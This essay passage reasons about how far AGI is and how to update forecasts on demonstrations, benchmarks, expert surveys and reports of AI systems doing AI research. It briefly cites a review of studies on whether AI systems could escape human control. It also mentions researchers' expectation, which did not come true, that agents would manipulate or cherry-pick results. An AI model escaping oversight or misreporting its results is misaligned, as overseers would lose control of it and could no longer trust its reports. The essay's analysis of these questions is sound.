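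How far a device appears to be ahead of the trend depends on the measure and on the curve fitted to earlier progress. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the *Great Eastern*, a British steamship about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of the trend on a linear or exponential curve, but only 11 or 13 years ahead on a curve that allows for accelerating growth. It also ran at a loss for years. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was more than 2,000 years ahead of the trend for very short messages. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have delivered a message of more than about 1,400 words sooner, and the cable failed after about a month.

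Some of the jumps occurred when a technology passed a threshold. The Wright Flyer could go about 30 miles per hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liner of 1909, but it could not fly nearly far enough to cross the Atlantic. Aircraft improved in both speed and range for 16 years without affecting the record for crossing the ocean. The first to cross nonstop, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the record-holding liner. Someone who followed only the record for crossing times would have been very surprised. Grace points out that people tracking the speed of rockets could plausibly have predicted a similar jump in 1957, when ballistic missiles became able to cross oceans.

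The study included two trends in AI, and neither had a jump of even ten years' worth of progress. One was the rating of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. The other was the error rate in an image-labelling contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012, when there were only two earlier years of results to compare it with. Two trends are too few to show that AI progresses smoothly.

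Grace also found that progress often speeds up after a jump. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of growth, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She warns that this was a quick observation that needs checking. If it is right, a forecaster who sees an AI system leap ahead of the trend should not expect progress to return to its old pace.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on early versions

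The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects AGI to arrive without a great leap in usefulness. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would still be enormously useful, so there should be systems already changing the world a great deal before AI transforms it.

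Paul Christiano expects the world economy to double within some four-year period before it ever doubles within a single year. It currently doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Doubling in 25 years takes growth of about 2.8% a year, and doubling in four takes about 19%. If he is right, several years of extraordinary growth will come before anything more extreme.

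Yudkowsky replied to the essay in a 2021 discussion with Christiano. He accepted that every technology has precursors but denied that a system with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. Chimpanzees share most of the human brain's design, yet they have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. The prototypes the Wrights built before the Flyer were not aircraft that flew 80% slower. Fermi's pile was almost able to sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did so.

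In a nuclear pile, steady progress can have a sudden effect. While the reproduction factor *k* is less than 1, one starting neutron leads to a total of 1 / (1 − *k*) neutrons, including itself.

| *k* | Total neutrons from one starting neutron |
|---|---|
| 0.87 | about 8 |
| 0.918 | about 12 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |
| 1 or more | no limit while *k* stays there |

A pile with *k* at 0.918 is 92% of the way to the threshold and practically useless as a source of power. Its output would have made a working reactor seem far off, but Fermi judged the pile by *k* and could tell that one was closer. The example supports Yudkowsky's claim that usefulness can arrive suddenly, but it also shows that people can see a threshold coming if they know what to measure.

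Christiano responds to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build reactors or spaceships. A trait that nobody is working on can change abruptly, but AI developers are working hard to make their systems useful, so usefulness should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky thinks this assumes too much. He argues that the human case shows a small change in design can produce many skills at once, and he sees no reason AI developers could not come across a similar change.

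In a later discussion with Christiano and Yudkowsky, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, explained that on Christiano's view new things first appear as poor, small-scale prototypes and have large effects only after much investment. On this view, AI's equivalent of the Wrights' first flight has already happened, perhaps with AlexNet or GPT-1, and today's models correspond to the improved aircraft that followed. For Yudkowsky, the first flight corresponds to the arrival of AGI itself, and today's models belong to the history of travel before it.

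So Christiano and Yudkowsky would interpret the same modest prototype differently. If Christiano is right, a system that earns little and changes little is probably a long way from AGI, and growing economic use is a sign that AGI is getting closer. If Yudkowsky is right, we should expect to see small effects both two years and thirty years before AGI, so we can infer little from them about how far away it is.

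They also disagreed about whether the history of other technologies is relevant at all. Yudkowsky doubted that bridges had anything to do with AGI. Cotra replied that bridges and AI only need to have in common that people are trying hard to improve them. In another conversation between Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger compared using base rates from other technologies to standing in a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books. His reason was that we already know general intelligence had an enormous effect once, when humans acquired it.

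The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah answered that if only one technology in 20 had an immediate large effect, he would start with a probability of about 5% that AGI would have one, then look for a reason to change that estimate. He considered "entirely new physics" such a reason for nuclear weapons, but saw nothing comparable separating AGI from a scaled-up version of current AI. Bensinger's example is a good reason not to stop at the base rate, but Shah's method is safer for anyone without a tested theory of intelligence, because it requires them to state what is special about AGI and how much difference that makes.

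Events since 2021 have not settled the dispute. Language models have become a large business and now write much software, as Christiano expected. But Yudkowsky had said that companies could profit from AGI's precursors under his view too, and the world economy has not yet doubled within four years or within one. They also tried to find a bet that would distinguish their views in the near term. Yudkowsky thought they would struggle to find one because each believed his own view already matched the present.

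### From GPT-1 to GPT-5

OpenAI published GPT-1 in 2018 and released GPT-5 in 2025, and people have argued over whether those seven years show how fast a new method could lead to AGI. In *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, Bouchard (2025) gave AGI essentially no chance of arriving within seven years. Bouchard said that language models would not lead to AGI, and thought that even if someone soon discovered a better method, it was extremely unlikely to go from conception to a working AGI in that time.

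A commenter who works on AI safety and doubts that language models will become AGI used their history to estimate how quickly another method might develop. The commenter argued that the method behind today's language models was obscure in 2018, known from one or two papers, and that most people then would have thought it absurd to predict what it could do seven years later: pass doctoral exams in every field and solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The next method might develop even faster, since researchers now have far more computing power and better software. The commenter suggested starting from roughly even odds that it would take seven years or less.

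Bouchard replied that the example fails whether or not language models lead to AGI. If they do, they had already taken seven years without getting there, and people who expected AGI soon thought it would take another two to seven, for a total of 9 to 14 years. If they don't, the example shows that AI can make a lot of progress in seven years, but not that a different method would make enough progress to reach AGI. The comparison works only if one assumes that this much progress would be enough, which is the point in dispute.

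For base rates, language models are an unfinished case, like fusion. On any definition of AGI they have not yet met, we know only that their interval from prototype to full-scale device is longer than eight years, counting from 2018 to late 2026. That is already longer than the intervals for ammonia and the atomic bomb.

But the commenter's main objection, that Bouchard was too confident, is right. Bouchard put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%. To support a figure that low from development times alone, a forecaster would need about 3,000 comparable technologies, none of which had taken seven years or less. No such record exists, and Haber's and Fermi's projects both took less than five years. Bouchard had other reasons, such as the weaknesses of current models, but conceded that the claim about a new method rested on intuition from watching the field.

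The commenter also doubted that anyone could say when a new method begins. Researchers may have worked on the right method for a decade in papers that few people read. It could then go quickly from its first impressive demonstration to AGI, even if its full development took much longer. Bouchard's comparison was the roughly four decades between 1970, when a researcher published the technique now used to train neural networks, and AlexNet's win in 2012. Both could be right, because Bouchard was counting from the first idea and the commenter from the point at which outsiders would notice it.

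### How long AI tests last

Recent test results are the best evidence for fast progress. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, then solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch said the tier could no longer distinguish between the best models.

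The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and reduced Tier 4 from 50 to 43 problems. Even if 42% of Tier 4 problems had been faulty, and right answers to them had always been marked wrong, the best model of July 2025 would have deserved about 9% instead of 5%, so the corrections explain very little of the rise.

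The best score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. In the exchange about GPT-1, Bouchard had cited scores below 30% on this test as evidence that language models fell well short of people, but that evidence was out of date within a year. Models took about five years, from 2019 to the end of 2024, to score above 80% on an earlier version of the puzzles.

Both tests went from nearly unsolved to nearly solved in about 14 months, but that interval isn't an estimate of the time left until AGI. Designers usually pick problems that are just too hard for the best current models and that a computer can grade, so how long a test goes unsolved depends partly on how hard they chose to make it. Developers also know what the test looks like and can train for it, whereas nobody can list every task an AGI would have to do.

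Designers also replace a test when models start to master it. ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 several months before the top score on ARC-AGI-2 reached 92.5%. The best model at first scored less than 1% on the new test. If each new test lasts 14 months, AGI will arrive in three and a half years if it is three tests away, or in about 23 years if it is 20 tests away. Test lifetimes may keep getting shorter, which would bring both dates forward, but we can't tell from the scores how many tests are left.

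Different abilities can also improve at very different speeds. If nine of the abilities that AGI requires take 14 months each and the tenth takes 15 years, AGI takes 15 years, even if developers work on all ten at once. FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-2 measure how well a model reasons about a problem it is given, not whether it can learn a job over several months, so their short lifetimes are weak evidence about how long it will take to develop models that can learn a job that way.

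## Deciding how far a demonstration should change an estimate

Weak evidence should still change an estimate a little, and probability theory gives a rule for how much. In an example with invented numbers, an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI is "near", meaning that it will arrive within five years. A company then shows a system doing something new. She estimates that such a demonstration had a 60% chance of happening if AGI is near and a 20% chance if it is further off. The likelihood ratio is 60% divided by 20%, or 3.

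Out of 1,000 observers in her position, AGI would be near for 100, and 60 of those would see the demonstration. AGI would not be near for the other 900, but 180 of those would see the demonstration too. AGI would therefore be near for 60 of the 240 observers who see the demonstration, so her estimate should rise to 25%. Multiplying odds gives the same answer more quickly. Her 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying by 3 gives 3 to 9, which is 25%.

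People easily overlook how likely a demonstration was to happen even if AGI is not near. If it was just as likely either way, it is no evidence that AGI is near. The history of AI gives some idea of how often demonstrations happen when AGI is not near. AGI was not five years away when Simon made his forecasts in 1957, when Bobrow wrote STUDENT in 1964, or when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. Programs that did one difficult thing for the first time were common in those years, so another such program should barely change anyone's estimate. History is less helpful for judging today's language models, because no earlier program could do so many different things.

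People can also agree about what a system did and still disagree about the ratio. For example, a system's low earnings give a ratio below 1 if Christiano is right that very useful forerunners will come before AGI, but a ratio of about 1 if Yudkowsky is right that AGI could arrive without them.

### Selective reporting and shared methods

If companies try many things in private and publish only what works, the demonstration becomes more likely even when AGI is far away. Suppose this selection raises the observer's probability of seeing the demonstration from 20% to 50% if AGI is far away, but leaves it at 60% if AGI is near. The ratio falls from 3 to 1.2, and her estimate rises from 10% to only about 12%. Selection would normally raise the 60% as well. If it rose to 80%, the ratio would be 1.6 and her estimate would be about 15%.

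Researchers and readers also select which results get attention. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of whether AI systems could escape human control. They chose the studies partly for their influence and warn that the set probably contains too many striking positive results, because null results attract less attention. Anyone who follows AI through the news sees a similarly skewed set of results.

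Suppose a second company now gives a similar demonstration, and the observer hasn't yet adjusted for selection. If the two demonstrations are independent, she multiplies her odds by 3 again, so 3 to 9 becomes 9 to 9, or a probability of 50%. They are independent if, once she knows whether AGI is near, the first system's success wouldn't help her predict the second's.

AI systems rarely meet that condition. If two companies train similar networks on similar text and use the same test, a flaw in the test will inflate both scores. Once the first system has passed, the second will probably pass too, whether or not AGI is near. If the observer puts that chance at 90% if AGI is near and 75% if it is not, the second ratio is only 1.2, and her estimate rises from 25% to 29% instead of to 50%.

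For the same reason, ARC Prize's six scores for GPT-6 Astra on one harness are closer to one piece of evidence than six. FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-2 overlap too, because both test reasoning about problems someone has already set. A second demonstration adds more evidence when it could have failed for a different reason, for example because it uses another method or has an independent judge.

### Expected successes and informative failures

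Before the first demonstration, the observer should have given it a 24% chance of success (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2). Success raises her estimate to 25%, while failure would have lowered it to about 5%. Weighted by their chances, these two results average 10%, her starting estimate. The average always equals the starting estimate, because an estimate should already include everything a person expects to learn.

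An expected success changes an estimate little. Suppose a company is about to release a new model, and an observer is almost sure that it will beat the previous one on a coding test. She gives this a 98% chance if AGI is near and a 94% chance if it is not. Success raises her probability that AGI is near from 10% to 10.4%, and failure lowers it to 3.6%. If she brings her forecast forward by a year after every new model, even though each improved about as much as she expected, she is counting the same trend repeatedly.

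A failure should change her estimate much less if something else could have caused it. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that a fault in the software around the model will ruin the test. Failure then lowers her estimate only to about 8.8%, because the fault becomes the most likely explanation. A fault of this kind was partly responsible for GPT-5.6 Sol's low first scores on ARC-AGI-3.

### Naming milestones beforehand

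This arithmetic can mislead an observer who chooses the event after seeing what happened. Suppose that 20 different achievements would each impress her, and that each has an independent 10% chance of happening next year even if AGI is far away. The chance that at least one will happen is then 88%, just as an unreliable robot will probably produce at least one good video in 20 takes. If she waits for an achievement and then asks how likely that one was, she will answer 10% and be impressed, even though something was very likely to impress her.

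Sceptics can make the opposite mistake by deciding, once a system has passed a test, that the test was never a good one. Writing down the milestone before the test guards against both errors. The note should give the task, the deadline, how much human help the system may have and who will judge the result. It should also give the observer's estimate after a success and after a failure. If her estimate is 10% now and she writes down 25% for success and 10% for failure, she has made a mistake, because her estimate could rise but never fall.

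Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked researchers what evidence would change their minds. They invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The interviews were about whether AI systems would automate AI research, a narrower question than when AGI will arrive.

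Milestones came up in 22 of the interviews. Eight mentioned coding ability, and five mentioned existence proofs, meaning concrete demonstrations of autonomous research that need not yet be reliable or general. Some of the suggestions were quite specific, but most would need more detail before anyone could judge whether a system had met them:

| Who suggested it | Milestone | What it leaves open |
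|---|---|---|
| A professor | A model writes 10,000 lines of code, all of them correct | Who checks the code, and how many attempts the model gets |
| A nonprofit researcher | An AI system trains a model with 7 billion parameters with very little human help, even if it can't do so reliably | How much "careful prompting" people may do |
| A PhD student | An AI system proposes a new way to refine trained models and confirms that it works at a scale of 30 billion | How different the idea must be from earlier ones |
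| A researcher at a large technology company | Models improve at judging research ideas in areas they were not trained on | How much they must improve |
| A scientist at a leading AI company | Time horizons reach 40 hours | How to measure this, since METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable |

The PhD student also named a large gain in training efficiency and expected AI systems to find one within a year or two. If they do, the student's opinion should change only slightly, because a milestone can change someone's mind a great deal only if they thought it was unlikely.

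The study is useful for learning what reasons people give, but not for estimating how common their views are. The researchers recruited ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations, and people who find the subject important were probably more willing to talk. Only one of the three researchers identified the themes in the transcripts. The interviews were also loosely structured, so someone who did not mention existence proofs may still find them convincing.

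Field and colleagues found that researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One interviewee, who had left a leading company, thought insiders were more confident because they had seen earlier objections turn out to be false. Others pointed out that believers are more likely to join these companies, and that the companies have investors to impress. These explanations could all be true, and we can't tell from them which group forecasts better.

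### How well experts have forecast

Most of the cautions above are about changing an estimate too much, but forecasters can also change one too little. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasts from its 2022 forecasting tournament with what had happened since. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The tournament's experts had on average given this an 8.6% chance, and its superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on other questions, had given it 2.3%. Both groups had also underestimated how well AI models would do on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

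A single occurrence doesn't refute an 8.6% forecast. The four misses also aren't independent, since rapid improvement in language models caused all of them. But they were all in the same direction, and someone who had left their estimates unchanged after each new demonstration since 2022 would have been badly wrong about the next three years of test results. The forecasts were about tests, so the misses don't show that the forecasters are too cautious about AGI.

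A smaller set of forecasts from 2026 was wrong in both directions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of twelve collaborators, taken before they learned the results of an experiment in which AI agents tried to write research papers. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that a paper would be good enough for a top conference, and a 60% chance that the agents would at least find something of minor interest. The agents did find something of minor interest, but no paper was good enough for a top conference. Respondents were too pessimistic about engineering. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about technical errors expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not resolve, but the agents overcame every technical obstacle except one. Seven of eleven also wrongly expected the agents to manipulate or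 cherry-pick their results.

### AI systems that do AI research

An AI system that could do AI researchers' work would matter mainly because it might greatly shorten the time left before AGI. It would not necessarily be AGI itself, because it might still be poor at many other cognitive tasks.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that by September 2026 the company had an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, chief executive Sam Altman had announced the milestone and its deadline in October 2025, along with a March 2028 deadline for a more capable AI researcher. However, the definition doesn't include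 a success rate, and OpenAI itself judged whether it had met the goal.

Anthropic published a different measure in the same month, reporting that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, AI working with no human in the loop. Claude "leads" a piece of work, at AL4, when it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt under human supervision. Anthropic rated its own work using Slack messages and other internal records. It found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously, as The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* also reports.

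Both companies measured everyday work, which is better evidence than a single polished video. But OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Researchers also chose which tasks to hand over, so success rates could have risen partly because researchers learned what the agents were good at. The rates could also understate the agents' progress if researchers were handing over harder tasks.

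The most useful figure in OpenAI's account is its rate of human intervention. Over six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. If agents succeeded at 70% of such tasks (an invented figure), they would have done less than 35% without help. Some of the interventions may have been unnecessary, so agents might have completed more tasks alone if nobody had stepped in. But a task of "a few days" is at least twice as long, and the intervention rate for such tasks is probably no lower.

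Employees' impressions are weaker evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a poll in which staff estimated that their output had grown about fourfold, and cautions that counting lines of code overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that a survey of staff about their use of the model provided little evidence about overall risk. Its reasons included the sample size, the way Anthropic framed the survey and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. That difficulty was large in an earlier METR trial, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025 but afterwards believed that the tools had made them 20% faster.

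### An outside test

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to know whether agents could do research with no fixed score to improve. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so that agents could not look up the answers. One question was whether a language model's personality could be broken down into traits that researchers could control by changing the model's weights. The other was how to raise an alarm when a model that predicts from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data.

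An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 of model use and extra money for computing. One author from each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would. The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

The agents did all the engineering, including searching the literature, repairing faulty computing set-ups and running hundreds of experiments. They started with sensible hypotheses, much like the original authors' first ideas, but abandoned them after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personality had planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. The other agent tried six approaches, rejected them all within fourteen hours, and then argued that the kind of alarm it had been looking for could not exist.

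Each agent could also ask a second AI system to review its drafts. In about fifteen rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human experts later criticised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Both agents spent less than half of their budget for model use.

Two rejections are a small sample. A system whose papers deserved acceptance 77% of the time would still fail twice in a row about 5% of the time. NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of submissions, so two human papers picked at random would both be rejected about 56% of the time. The reviewers' detailed criticisms are more informative than the count, because they describe bad judgement rather than near misses.

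The experiment also has possible biases, most of which Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, had answered the same questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But the researchers tried to help the agents succeed by running pilot tests, improving the software and extending the deadline by a day. They also repeated one of the two tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw most of the same faults. However, they couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released more capable models.

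Agents do much better when a program can score every attempt. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude agents looked for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, and were scored on how much of the performance gap between the two models the training recovered. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the agents recovered 97% of the gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers. The agents didn't have to decide what to measure or whether the question was worth asking, which were the decisions that went wrong in the outside test.

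Fifteen of the people Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. Results since then fit that expectation and make it doubtful that more progress in engineering will be enough to automate research. In Kirgis and colleagues' tests, greater reasoning effort improved the agents' writing and use of the literature, but the main faults remained.

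One possible solution is to train agents on the verdicts of AI reviewers, but this experiment doesn't show whether those reviewers would recognise a good paper. They rejected both papers, and both were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

### From share of work to pace

Some people expect AI research to become a chain reaction, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. To judge that comparison, we would need a measure, like Fermi's reproduction factor *k*, of how much each improvement in AI adds to the next, and we would need to know the value above which progress sustains itself. Neither company has published such a measure, and the share of work that Claude leads is a different quantity.

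A large share of automated work can produce a surprisingly small gain in speed. If AI takes over a fraction *f* of the work and does it *s* times as fast, while the rest goes on as before, the whole project speeds up by this factor:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much a faster part speeds up a whole machine. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly, the speed-up would be 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35. Even if AI did 90% of the work at twice the human speed, the speed-up would be only about 1.8. The 1.35 figure leaves out Claude's help on work it doesn't lead, so the true gain could be larger.

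The Next Web reports that people at Anthropic now can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. OpenAI likewise expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent use. Its agents put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday, but eWeek points out that this ratio measures how much work the company hands over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

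Extrapolating Anthropic's index gives very different dates for reaching 100%, depending on the curve. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August would reach it in early 2028. If the share kept doubling at the same rate, it would reach 100% in November 2026. Claude could lead every task at AL4 and still need a person to supervise all of them, so neither date would mark the arrival of a fully automated researcher.

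We can now sort the results by the four claims. Here, the possibility claim is that AI systems can do AI research, and the route claim is that present methods lead to automating all of it. The distance claim is that little work remains before full automation, and the date claim is that it will happen soon.

| Result | Possibility | Route | Distance | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research intern | Supports it for well-defined tasks with human help | Some support | Little support | Little support, since OpenAI judged its own deadline |
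| Anthropic's index | Supports it for supervised work | Some support | Little support, with no work at AL5 | Some support, if the rise continues |
| Anthropic's experiment with a fixed score | Supports it where a program can keep score | Some support | No support | No support |
| Kirgis and colleagues' test | Supports it for engineering, not for judgement | Mild evidence against | Evidence against, for the models tested | Mild evidence against |

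The observer who began at 10% might give OpenAI's announcement a likelihood ratio of 1.2, because a company with a public deadline and a flexible definition would probably have announced success either way. She might give Anthropic's index 1.5, which allows for the self-rating and for the similarity between the two companies' agents, and the two rejected papers 0.8 together. The product of these ratios is 1.44, which raises her estimate from 10% to about 14%. Someone more impressed by the index, who gave it 2.5 and agreed with her on everything else, would end at about 21%. The ratios are judgements, but writing them down shows where the two people disagree.

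A result she does not already expect could change her estimate much more. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with more papers and newer models. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the original authors will accept at least one of the agents' papers if AGI is near, and a 15% chance if it is not. An acceptance would raise her estimate from 14% to about 35%, and rejection of every paper would lower it to about 9%.
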